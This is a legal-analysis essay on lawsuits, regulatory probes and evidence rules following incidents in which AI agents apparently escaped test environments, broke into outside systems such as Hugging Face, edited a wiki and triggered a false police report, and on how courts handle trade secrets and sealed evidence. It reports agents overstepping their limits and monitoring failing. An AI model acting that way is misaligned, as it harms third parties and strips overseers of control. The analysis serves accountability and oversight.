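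Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* quotes Bonta's newsletter of 22 November, in which he repeated that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags". Bonta had sued six days earlier. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint, so OpenAI's formal response may not have been due until mid-December.

### The non-profits' request for a freeze

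Four days before California sued, Public Citizen and three other non-profit groups filed a case in the same court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the groups want the companies banned from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best current model.

The groups also rely on the Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that they call unlawful:

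- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively;
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence;
- putting advanced systems into use despite a risk of catastrophe;
- using or releasing systems that break into other organisations' computers;
- using or releasing systems that their developers may be unable to contain.

Platkin LLP, the law firm representing the groups, supports the case with recent incidents and the companies' own warnings. The incidents include an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, which news reports linked to OpenAI, and a false report to the Philadelphia police, which news reports linked to Anthropic. The groups also cite a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI acted autonomously. A developer can still dispute that its system caused the harm or that it could have foreseen the harm.

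The non-profits must first show standing, the right to bring the case. A state authority can sue under the Unfair Competition Law without having suffered a loss, but since 2004 a private plaintiff has had to show that it lost money or property because of the unfair practice. The groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

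In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that the staff time a doctors' association spent responding to an insurer's policy could count as a loss if the policy threatened the association's existing mission and the time was not spent on the lawsuit itself. A group that campaigned on children's online safety might show that it moved staff from that work to respond to rogue agents. An organisation founded to campaign about AI would find this harder, because responding to AI risks was already its job. The groups will also have to connect their spending to each company they are suing.

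Even with standing, the groups are asking a lot of a judge, who would have to decide what "more capable" means when a new model is better at biology but worse at coding. California judges can decline to apply the Unfair Competition Law when a case would require them to make complex economic policy, and the companies will probably argue that this one does. They can also point out that the legislature regulated frontier models in SB 53 and did not ban them. The groups' best answer is that a law requiring companies to describe their risks doesn't permit them to impose those risks on everyone else.

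A freeze would do little about past concealment. Much of the groups' evidence is what executives have said openly, and the order the groups want would not reveal a hidden test result. Bot Mutiny reports a separate lawsuit that puts the opposite pressure on the companies, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

### Claims by organisations that agents entered

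Hugging Face or the owner of a hijacked wiki would have a more direct claim. US federal law and California law both let victims of unauthorised computer access sue for compensation and an injunction. The federal statute generally requires losses of at least $5,000 within a year, which could exclude a small website. California's statute has no minimum and lets owners recover the reasonable cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything.

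Both laws target people who act knowingly or intentionally, so they are awkward to apply when no one told the agent to attack. The victim might argue that OpenAI knew its agents were breaking into systems and let the tests continue. That argument would be stronger for break-ins that happened after a clear internal warning than for the first escape. A negligence claim would not require intent, but California courts often refuse to award compensation for negligence that causes only financial loss.

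Late notice raises a separate question of causation. Suppose an agent finds a weakness in a company's website in June, and the developer discovers this in August but says nothing until September. If criminals use the same weakness in July, the developer could not have warned the company in time. If they use it in late August, the company can argue that a prompt warning would have given it time to make repairs. The compensation the developer owes may therefore depend on when its staff learned of the incident.

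### Florida and the other states

PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida filed a ten-count complaint over the safety of ChatGPT on 1 June, before the Hugging Face attack. The complaint names five OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally, and seeks damages, disgorgement, an injunction and up to $10,000 per violation of the state's consumer law. In its announcement, the Florida Attorney General's Office accused OpenAI and Altman of ignoring safety warnings from inside and outside the company.

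Florida went further in September, requesting an order to stop OpenAI from building new models without outside oversight. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI responded that it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had additional safeguards. It also said safety rules should apply to the whole industry.

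The pause makes an urgent order harder to justify, because Florida usually has to show that serious harm is likely to occur before trial. However, a company can end a voluntary pause at any time, so a judge may still want an enforceable promise. The order Florida wants would also govern models that nobody outside OpenAI has used, while its original complaint mainly concerns children and other ChatGPT users. The state will need to show how restricting those models would address the violations it alleged in June.

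Eight other states sued OpenAI in October over similar harm to users. They too want the courts to address more than ChatGPT, and have asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. There is no agreed test for this, so OpenAI could reasonably object that it would not know how to comply.

### The Federal Trade Commission

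The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began investigating AI companies in the summer and confirmed the investigation on 30 September. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, connected the news to scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents. On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, its equivalent of a subpoena. The demands were for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC also planned to subpoena other organisations.

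The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Omitting a fact can be deceptive if it makes another statement misleading, for instance when a company advertises its security but leaves out a recent failure that would have mattered to customers. The FTC has to connect the statement to consumers, which is easier for a claim about ChatGPT's privacy than for a description of an internal experiment.

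The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, and in 2021 the Supreme Court restricted the agency's power to obtain refunds directly from a court. A case usually ends in an order, often by agreement, that bans further deception and may require regular outside assessments for years. The company risks substantial penalties if it breaks the order. For an undisclosed safety failure, the assessments could be more useful than a modest fine because they would let outsiders check whether the company had fixed its monitoring.

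### The European Commission

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, examine a model and interview people who agree to speak. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk, and it can restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. A company that builds products on someone else's model can complain to the Commission about the model's developer, but the Commission decides what to do.

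Bot Mutiny cites a Euronews report that the European AI Office has sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that hacked outside organisations. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to those incidents. It is unclear whether the Act covers internal research models, and the Hugging Face attack happened three weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The Commission could more easily pursue a continuing failure, such as a required report that was still missing in September.

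The Commission may have a simpler case over a developer's answers to its formal requests than over the original incident. It can fine a developer for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, even if it never proves that the incident broke the law. California's attorney general, by contrast, has to persuade a court that OpenAI's subpoena answers were inadequate, and so far he has used those answers only to support other claims.

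### Investors

Investors gain stronger claims when a developer sells its shares to the public. US law requires a registration statement for such a sale, and Anthropic filed an amended one on 10 November 2026. If a registration statement contains a material falsehood or omits a fact needed to keep it from misleading investors, people who bought shares issued under it can sue. They don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them, but they must trace their shares to that statement.

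Someone who buys later in the market usually relies on a different rule, which requires proof that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. In 2024, the Supreme Court held that pure silence doesn't violate the rule's main provision. The omission must make something the company said misleading. A developer that boasts of passing its dangerous-capability tests may therefore face a claim it might have avoided by saying nothing about them.

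Warnings about future risks don't always protect a company from investor lawsuits. In 2018, Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Google did not disclose the flaw for months, while its parent, Alphabet, told investors that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court revived the investors' lawsuit in 2021, and Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million. Similarly, an AI developer could mislead investors by describing an AI agent's escape as a possibility when it had already happened.

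The non-profits quote Anthropic's filing to show how dangerous AI is, but they don't accuse the company of misleading investors. A shareholder making that accusation would have to show that an omitted incident or test result was important to the value of the shares. Compensation would also depend on the share price, so shareholders might recover nothing if an alarming test result didn't lower it, however much danger the result revealed to other people.

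### What the penalties amount to

Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. OpenAI has not confirmed the figure. If it is right, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million for a violation would equal about seven and a half minutes of the company's revenue.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Equivalent in OpenAI's revenue at $70 billion a year |
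|---|---|---|
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation for each defendant | About 1 second |
| Florida's consumer law, as cited in its suit | $10,000 per violation | About 4.5 seconds |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 7.5 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 11 days |

For a company with turnover of $70 billion, the maximum EU fine would be $2.1 billion, or 2,100 times the maximum for one SB 53 violation. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. The Commission could impose a smaller fine than the maximum, which it would calculate from the previous financial year's turnover. For a fast-growing company, that turnover is lower than its latest sales suggest.

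The penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI defendants, the Unfair Competition Law would allow a penalty of $400,000, or three minutes of OpenAI's revenue. But courts can also count misleading messages. In 2022, a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic implants, based on roughly 240,000 violations at $1,250 each. If OpenAI's assurances reached millions of users, the state could argue for a much larger penalty, although the judge would have discretion over the count and the amount.

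SB 53 offers less room to count multiple violations, since missing one incident report looks like one violation. A product that brings in 1% of $70 billion in annual revenue earns about $1.9 million a day. A developer that delayed such a product by a day to finish a promised test could lose more revenue than the maximum penalty for skipping the test. The fine alone would not deter the developer from skipping it, though bad publicity, lost customers and further lawsuits may.

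### Penalties or court orders

A penalty is relatively easy to enforce because once the court sets the amount, the company pays, and nobody has to supervise its engineers. A penalty can also punish a failure that no repair can undo, such as staying silent until after the danger has passed. But the people affected may still not know what happened. If penalties rise with the number of known incidents, a company may also have less reason to search its old records thoroughly.

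A court could address the failure to disclose directly by ordering a developer to list every loss of control since a certain date, explain how it searched for them and have a senior executive swear to the result. This would cost little for a company with good records, and it could reduce the dispute over the 80 incidents to a question of evidence. The court would need to protect information that could help hackers or competitors, so the developer might give some of the list only to the state.

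Affected organisations need a court order requiring the developer to notify them more than they need a public report. The court could set a deadline for contacting each organisation and specify what the notice must contain, including the times of access and the files that agents opened. A small website owner might also need the developer to pay someone to interpret the evidence. An order at the end of a trial would come too late for most repairs.

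Orders to repair a company's safeguards can prevent the next failure but are harder to write. An order that requires a particular monitoring tool may soon be out of date, and if it requires only "adequate" monitoring, the two sides will argue about what that means. A workable order might require live monitoring of every test in which agents can use the internet, with an outside expert reporting to the court on compliance. OpenAI says it has made many improvements, and the expert could check whether they work.

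Appeals can also delay repairs. While a company appeals, California generally suspends an order that requires it to take new action, but not one that forbids it to do something. The state might therefore prefer an order forbidding tests without live monitoring to one requiring OpenAI to build a monitoring system. Judges look at what an order does as well as how it is worded, so careful drafting would not always avoid the delay.

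An order to stop gives the strongest protection while the facts are uncertain, and it does not require anyone to predict how an agent might escape. It also does the most damage if the danger turns out to be exaggerated. Stopping one developer may simply move customers and researchers to its rivals, whose safeguards could be worse. A judge is therefore more likely to stop a particular kind of test than all development. OpenAI could then continue training models on isolated computers, and its network records would help show whether it had obeyed.

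## Protecting trade secrets while a case is heard

In the United States, a claimant gets a developer's internal records through discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant documents and let its witnesses answer questions under oath. The copyright lawsuits against OpenAI are the best guide to how this works, because judges have repeatedly decided which of the company's records its opponents may see.

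### The request and the objections

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the July attack, it could ask for the agents' logs, the security alerts from those weeks and the messages of the staff who received the alerts. It would first want a court order to preserve these records. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) describes how the court in the copyright litigation ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT's outputs as evidence.

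OpenAI could object that some of the records are irrelevant. Federal courts require evidence to bear on a claim or defence and to be proportionate to the needs of the case. California's courts, which are hearing the state's lawsuit, also allow requests that are reasonably likely to lead to usable evidence. In the copyright litigation, OpenAI argued that "99.99%" of a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations was irrelevant to the claims, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to produce them all, partly because conversations that copied nothing could still bear on its fair use defence. Similarly, if a developer argues in its defence that its agents almost always behave well, the logs of uneventful tests become relevant.

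A company may also object that producing the records is too burdensome. The news organisations suing OpenAI originally wanted 120 million conversations and accepted its offer of 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the matches. A company that runs the search controls what it finds, and its opponent can't check what the search missed. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order for the whole sample in January 2026, finding that no authority required her to choose the least burdensome method. Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that follows AI lawsuits, reports that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets, of 78 million and 10 million logs, and found that a witness testifying for the company had not been properly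 prepared.

California protects trade secrets more strongly. A company can refuse to disclose one unless the refusal would conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice. Once the company shows that the secret exists, the claimant must explain specifically why she needs it to prove her case. In 1992, a California appeals court protected Bridgestone/Firestone's rubber formulas from people suing over a tyre failure, because their expert had not explained precisely why he needed them. Hugging Face could more easily explain why it needed a log of what agents did on its servers.

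OpenAI could also claim privilege for confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. A lawyer's advice on whether SB 53 required an incident report would normally stay secret, but an engineer's alert would not become privileged just because someone forwarded it to a lawyer. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reports that Wang rejected most of OpenAI's privilege claims over one group of messages because the messages were not legal advice.

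### Protective orders and lawyers-only access

A judge who allows a request can still limit who sees the answer. A developer that wants a protective order has to show good cause, usually a specific harm that wider disclosure would cause. The Northern District of California's *Patent Local Rule 2-2 Interim Model Protective Order*, a template from the federal court that covers San Francisco, says it does not protect everything the parties exchange.

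Protective orders typically have a "confidential" tier and a stricter "attorneys' eyes only" tier. A federal *Protective Order* reserves the stricter label for material whose disclosure would create a substantial risk of serious harm that less restrictive means could not avoid. It also bars current and former employees of either party or its competitors from serving as experts, which in an AI case would exclude many of the people best able to read the logs.

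Lawyers-only access lets the claimant's lawyers see documents that the developer might otherwise fight for months to withhold. But Hugging Face's own engineers, who know its systems best, could not read them without permission. The public usually can't see them at this stage either, because it has no general right to documents that the parties exchange but don't file with the court. A lawyer who found evidence of danger to another company might be unable to warn it, so the claimant should ask for a term that lets the lawyers take such evidence to a regulator or the judge.

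Developers can also overuse the lawyers-only label. In *Authors Guild v. OpenAI Inc*, Wang (2025) put the number of documents with that label at about 13,500, half of what OpenAI had produced. The news organisations wanted to show some of them to named executives. OpenAI proposed that its opponents review the documents again and choose at most 500. Wang thought it unlikely that OpenAI had labelled so many documents without any way to sort them, and told the two sides to keep negotiating.

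### Inspection in a secure room

Some material is too valuable to send even to the other side's lawyers. In the lawsuit by *The New York Times*, the court allowed inspection of ChatGPT's source code only in a secure room with no internet connection. The rules for such a room may also be secret. When a federal court in California published its *Case Protective Order* (2018), it blacked out much of the description of a secure room.

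*Tremblay v. OpenAI* shows how a court can order disclosure and restrict it at the same time. A group of authors sought all of English Colang, a dataset that OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. OpenAI offered only documents of at least 20,000 words, arguing that producing the rest would be burdensome and would put the data on a less secure system. The authors replied that the long documents would not reveal every copy of their work. In late January 2025, Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ordered OpenAI to produce the complete dataset in its original format. According to *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, he let OpenAI keep the dataset's size and technical specifications out of the public file and told the parties to file a new security plan under seal. The authors got their evidence without OpenAI having to reveal the data to its competitors, though the public learned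 little about what the dataset contained.

Inspection on the developer's equipment is safer for the developer but leaves the claimant dependent on it. OpenAI gave the news organisations two virtual machines, computers simulated in software, on which to search its training data. Partway through, the programs and search results on one of them disappeared. The news organisations, which had spent more than 150 hours on the work, blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed the way they had used the system. A claimant inspecting agent logs should insist on keeping her own copy of her search results, even if the logs can't leave the room.

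### Court experts and private examination by the judge

A judge who can't follow the technical dispute may appoint an independent expert. California judges can do so whenever a case may need expert evidence, and the parties normally share the cost. The expert could inspect a model's records and report whether they support the developer's account, without showing the records to the claimant. The claimant may save money but loses some control over what the expert investigates. The choice of expert matters a great deal because many specialists have worked for a developer or hope to.

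In camera review, in which the judge examines a document privately, suits disputes over a few documents. California law allows it for a claimed trade secret when the judge can't otherwise decide whether the protection applies. California judges generally can't demand to see communications with lawyers to decide whether they are privileged, although federal judges sometimes can. Private review protects the developer from unnecessary disclosure, but the claimant has to argue about a document she hasn't read, and the judge may miss the importance of a line that an engineer would notice.

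### When a court may seal its file

The public gains a stronger right to see documents when the parties use them to ask a judge to decide the case. Before sealing such a document, a California judge must find that:

- an overriding interest outweighs the public's right of access and supports sealing;
- disclosure would probably harm that interest;
- the order covers no more than necessary;
- no less restrictive method would work.

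An agreement between the parties is not enough to keep evidence secret at trial. If the claimant relies on a document that only the lawyers were allowed to see, the developer has to justify its secrecy again. This test doesn't apply to documents filed only for a dispute over discovery, so the public may never see the evidence if the case settles before trial.

### Why claimants still fail to get the evidence

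Cen, Ismael and Zheng argue in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* that these rules can trap a claimant. She has to show why she needs a record before the developer must give her any evidence, but she can't show that without first seeing some of the evidence. They call the result the "privatization of proof", because companies decide in practice what a court can learn.

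Two courts ruled differently on whether defendants could see the source code of TrueAllele, software that estimates how strongly DNA evidence links a suspect to a crime. In *Chubbs*, a California appeals court denied access, reasoning that published descriptions and validation studies were enough. In *Pickett*, a New Jersey court granted it. The developer had written six of the seven published studies himself, and an audit of a similar program had found a flaw that its documentation didn't reveal. A safety claimant could use *Pickett* to argue that a system card is no substitute for the test records, since the developer writes the card.

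In *Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed a judge to use a risk score in sentencing even though the defendant could not find out how the program weighed the information about him. The court allowed this because he could see that information and his score. In *Mehrara*, a Canadian court refused a visa applicant most of the records she wanted from an immigration tool, accepting that the tool only organised information for officers. UnitedHealth, an American insurer, argued similarly in *Lokken* that its algorithm only guided decisions about patients' care, but the case could continue because the insurer's policies had promised that doctors would make those decisions. A developer's published safety framework might help a claimant in the same way, by giving her a specific promise to compare with the records.

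Access alone may not be enough. Cen and colleagues list seven advantages that developers tend to have: models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and the software infrastructure needed for testing. One kind of access can sometimes replace another, so a developer that won't release its model might instead run the claimant's tests under supervision.

They propose a test in three steps:

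1. The judge asks whether the claimant lacks the evidence to prove her case, but could prove it with the developer's access. If not, the request fails.
2. The judge divides the money the requested access would save the claimant by the developer's expected loss from granting it. The result must be at least as high as it would be for the minimum access needed to reproduce the events behind the claim.
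3. The developer may propose a safer alternative that is just as useful to the claimant.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the minimum is the log of one test, which would cost $2 million to recreate. Disclosing it would expose the developer to an expected loss of $200,000, so the ratio of recreation cost to expected loss is 10. The claimant asks for the whole model, which would cost $100 million to recreate. A leak of the model would cost the developer $20 billion and has a 0.1% chance of happening, so the expected loss is $20 million and the ratio is only 5. The judge would therefore refuse the model but allow the log.

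The arithmetic is simpler than it would be in a real dispute, where each side would contest every figure. The test also counts only the developer's financial risk and omits the danger to others if a leaked record helped someone attack a hospital. Under the third step, a developer could choose to let the court assume the worst about the missing evidence. The claimant might then win her case, but nobody outside the company would learn what had happened.

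The cases show how evidence disputes can decide a lawsuit, but not how often they do, because Cen and colleagues did not take a representative sample. The criminal and immigration cases also followed different rules from those for a civil claim against a developer.

### xAI's claim that disclosure destroys its property

A protective order preserves a trade secret that publication would destroy. xAI, now SpaceX's AI business, objects to publication on this ground in its challenge to AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. In its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that if OpenAI learned that xAI was using an important dataset, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it too.

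The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that a trade secret can count as property. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, explains that xAI makes two claims against California on this basis. The first is that the state is taking its secrets outright, a claim Hattingh believes nobody has ever won over trade secrets. The second is that the regulation goes too far, which a court decides by weighing the economic damage, the law's public purpose and whether xAI could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret when it invested in it.

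On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law for xAI while the case continued. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had described the industry in general terms and had not alleged that its own datasets or cleaning methods were distinctive, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries of their training data, which made it harder to believe that a summary must reveal something valuable. xAI could still win with better evidence, particularly since the law also covers models released before it passed.

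xAI appealed, and a panel of judges appeared sceptical at the hearing on 18 November, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no published decision as of 28 November, so the law remained in force. Hattingh expects SB 53 to withstand a similar trade-secret claim more easily, because it concerns catastrophic risks and lets companies redact their secrets. xAI's separate free-speech argument is a greater threat to SB 53. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad ruling for the company could endanger almost any law that makes businesses publish information.

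The property argument is much weaker against a request for evidence in a lawsuit. If only lawyers and approved experts see a dataset, competitors don't learn what it contains, so it keeps its value. The developer's remaining legitimate worry is a leak, and a court can reduce that risk by requiring that the dataset be viewed in a secure room.

### Private arbitration and confidential settlement

Developers can avoid much of this process by agreeing in advance to arbitration, in which a private decision-maker hears the dispute instead of a court. In *The Case for Keeping AI Disputes Out of Court* (2026), the law firm Goodwin recommends arbitration to AI companies. It says special rules from JAMS, a large American arbitration provider, set levels of confidentiality from the start and let qualified experts examine AI systems in a secure environment. Goodwin expects a decision within months, compared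 with nearly three years for an average federal civil case. The firm sells advice to such companies, and its article carries a notice that it may count as advertising.

A claimant may also value arbitration for its speed and for an arbitrator who understands the technology. But an arbitrator's decision doesn't bind later courts, and the parties can usually appeal it only on narrow grounds. If ten customers bring separate arbitrations over the same faulty safeguard, each may have to find the evidence again and may not know about the others. California requires arbitration companies to publish basic facts about consumer and employment cases, such as the business's name and who won, but not the evidence.

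Arbitration requires the parties' agreement, so it mainly affects customers, business partners and employees. The owner of the German wiki presumably had no contract with OpenAI that would keep a claim over the agents' edits out of court.

A confidential settlement can hide a failure even after a public lawsuit has begun. The claimant gets a guaranteed payment, sometimes a larger one in return for silence, but other victims get no warning. General Motors confidentially settled lawsuits over a faulty ignition switch before recalling the cars in 2014, and its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. Florida law makes an agreement unenforceable to the extent that it conceals a public hazard, which is something that has caused injury and is likely to do so again. The law might therefore not cover an intrusion by an AI agent that hurt nobody.

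### Which employee claims can go to arbitration

An employer can generally require arbitration of retaliation claims under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower rule, and probably under SB 53 too. California tried to stop employers from making arbitration a condition of employment, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that federal law overrode the ban. California's Supreme Court still requires a neutral arbitrator, adequate access to evidence, a written decision and the remedies a court could award, and the employer must pay the costs unique to arbitration.

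Some claims go to arbitration only if the employee chooses it after the dispute arises. Since 2022, employees have been able to take sexual harassment and assault claims to court whatever their contracts say. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies who report securities fraud, and they can't waive their right to go to court in advance. Anthropic's staff would gain this protection if the company completes its planned share sale. But federal appeals courts have allowed employers to force arbitration of retaliation claims under Dodd-Frank, the other main law for financial whistleblowers.

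A contract between an employee and her company doesn't bind the state, so California's Labor Commissioner can still sue over retaliation. Employees can also sue for certain civil penalties on the state's behalf. In such a suit, the employer can force claims about the employee's own treatment into arbitration, but claims about her colleagues can remain in court.

### Releasing an evaluation report in part

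Suppose a large developer advertises that its new model passed every cyberattack test. A business customer sues and obtains an unpublished report of a test the model failed. The developer wants to seal all 60 pages. The judge could instead divide the report according to who may see each part. Only the two sides' lawyers and approved experts could see the parts marked "restricted", and only the judge and a court-appointed expert could see the parts marked "sealed".

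| Part of the report | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model, test date, danger tested and overall result | Open | The public needs these to compare the advertisement with the facts, and they reveal no method |
| Outline of the safeguards, tools and number of attempts | Open | The result means little without the test conditions |
| Detailed scores and records of the model's reasoning | Restricted | Experts can check the summary, while competitors can't study the model |
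| Test questions and answers | Restricted | Publication could let future models learn the answers and spoil the test |
| Names of junior staff | Restricted, with job titles open | Readers need to know how senior the recipients were, not who they were |
| Working code for attacking a flaw that nobody has repaired | Sealed | Anyone who obtained it could use it |

If the danger was catastrophic, the developer would struggle to call the overall result a trade secret, even if it objects that disclosure would help its rivals. SB 53 already required it to publish a summary of its risk assessment. Losing sales because of an accurate report of the failure is not a reason to seal the result either. The judge could also order the developer to tell the software's maker about the flaw immediately, and could set a date to reconsider the sealed pages once the maker has repaired it.

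## Closed hearings for security-sensitive evidence

Restricting evidence to the lawyers is usually enough when a leak would only cost the developer money. But some AI evidence could help someone make a weapon or break into a hospital's computers, and a government may object to any outsider reading it. The judge can then leave the evidence out, so that neither side can use it. Some countries also allow a closed hearing that excludes the public and one of the parties.

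### Evidence that may be too dangerous to share

A test report can safely include the finding that a model gave expert help with a pathogen. The questions, the correct answers and the model's successful replies are harder to share, because together they may amount to instructions. Outside evaluators may also resist disclosure, even when the developer agrees to it. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Position* that tests in fields such as cybersecurity may contain harmful information, and that a developer could train its models on any questions it sees.

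When evidence describes an unrepaired software flaw, a court can often just seal the details until the maker fixes it. A closed hearing makes more sense when the case is urgent, such as when a judge must decide within days whether to stop a test.

The government decides who may read classified benchmarks. A lawyer without security clearance generally can't see a classified document, even under a protective order. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the threshold, and officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". A developer could therefore know that its model had done alarmingly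 well on a government test but be unable to tell its customers or most of its own lawyers.

### The UK's closed material procedure

Under public interest immunity, British ministers have long been able to ask a judge to keep a sensitive document out of a case. When former Guantánamo Bay detainees sued the security services for alleged complicity in their mistreatment, the government wanted to go further and defend itself with evidence that the detainees would never see. In *Al Rawi v Security Service* (2011), the Supreme Court held that judges could not allow this in an ordinary claim for damages unless Parliament gave them the power. By then the government had settled the detainees' claims.

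Parliament provided the power in the Justice and Security Act 2013, which covers civil cases in the High Court and the courts above it. A closed material procedure works as follows:

1. A minister or one of the parties asks the court to declare that it may use the procedure. The court can also do this on its own initiative. A minister must first have considered public interest immunity.
2. The judge decides whether the case would otherwise require someone to disclose material that would damage national security, and whether the procedure is in the interests of the fair and effective administration of justice. Commercial harm is not enough.
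3. The Attorney General appoints a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who represents the excluded party's interests in the closed hearing.
4. The judge goes through the secret material with the special advocate and the side that holds it. If disclosing an item would damage national security, the judge must allow that side to withhold it, but must consider ordering a gist, a summary for the excluded party.
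5. Once the parties have finished exchanging evidence, the judge reviews whether the case still needs the procedure.
6. The judge gives an open judgment and, if necessary, a closed one. Either side can appeal through the ordinary courts, which can also sit in closed session.

A party that fails to persuade the judge to keep a document secret can still refuse to hand it over. The judge can then bar the party from relying on the document or make it concede the point the document concerns.

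The special advocate can talk freely to the excluded party until he reads the secret material. After that he needs the court's permission to talk to her, and the government can object. She can still write to him, but she has to guess what he needs to know. More than 50 special advocates told the government in 2011 that closed procedures were "inherently unfair". Their view deserves weight because they had seen the secret evidence and knew the limits on what they could do with it.

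How much a gist must reveal depends on what is at stake. *AF (No 3)* (2009) concerned control orders, which imposed restrictions such as curfews on terrorism suspects. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that suspects must learn enough about the allegations to give their special advocates effective instructions, even if the government considered the information secret. The government dropped some control orders rather than disclose more.

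Two years later, the Supreme Court refused to extend this guarantee to Kashif Tariq, an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance after the police arrested two of his relatives. He was claiming discrimination, and his liberty was not at risk. The 2013 act requires judges only to consider ordering a gist. A dismissed AI evaluator's position would be closer to Tariq's than to AF's, so she could not count on receiving a gist.

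The government must report to Parliament each year on how often courts use the procedure. It counted 5 applications in the act's first year and 11 in its second. The act requires figures for applications, declarations and judgments, but not for how many excluded claimants won, so the reports can't show whether the procedure favours the government.

### The Investigatory Powers Tribunal

The UK also has a standing tribunal for complaints about secret surveillance, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. It can hear a complaint from a researcher who suspects that MI5 read her messages to a journalist, but not a claim that a private developer hid a test result.

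The complainant doesn't have to prove the surveillance first. The tribunal can demand the agency's records and examine them in private, sometimes with help from its own lawyer, the counsel to the tribunal. If she loses, the tribunal tells her only that it has made no determination in her favour, so she can't tell whether the agency watched her lawfully or didn't watch her at all. If she wins, she receives a summary of the findings that leaves out anything that would damage national security.

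By the end of 2012, the tribunal had upheld ten of roughly 1,500 complaints. A low rate was to be expected because many people complain on suspicion alone, but outsiders can't check the cases that failed. Closed hearings can also lead to disclosure. After one, the government agreed to publish some of the rules under which the British agency GCHQ received communications from the NSA. The tribunal then held in 2015 that the arrangement had been unlawful until the public knew about those rules.

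### Classified evidence in American courts

The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 applies only to criminal cases, such as the prosecution of an employee for leaking a classified benchmark. Prosecutors can privately ask the judge to let them give the defence a redacted document, a summary, or an admission of the relevant facts in place of classified material. A substitute used at trial must leave the defendant with substantially the same ability to defend himself. If the judge rejects the substitute and the Attorney General still won't release the information, the judge can dismiss the charges. The act wouldn't help a customer or a dismissed employee who brought a civil claim against a developer.

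In civil cases, the federal government can claim the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court. OpenAI or Anthropic could not claim it, but the government could intervene in a lawsuit against either company to do so. The head of the responsible department must first consider the matter personally. If the judge finds a reasonable danger that disclosing the evidence would harm national security, neither side can use it. The judge may also dismiss the case if it can't continue fairly without that evidence.

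The modern rule comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The widows of three civilians killed in the crash of an Air Force bomber asked for the accident report. The government said the flight had involved secret equipment, and the Supreme Court upheld the claim without reading the report. Decades later, relatives found a declassified copy, which criticised the aircraft's maintenance but did not describe the secret equipment. A federal appeals court refused to reopen the case in 2005, reasoning that even ordinary details about the bomber might have been sensitive at the time.

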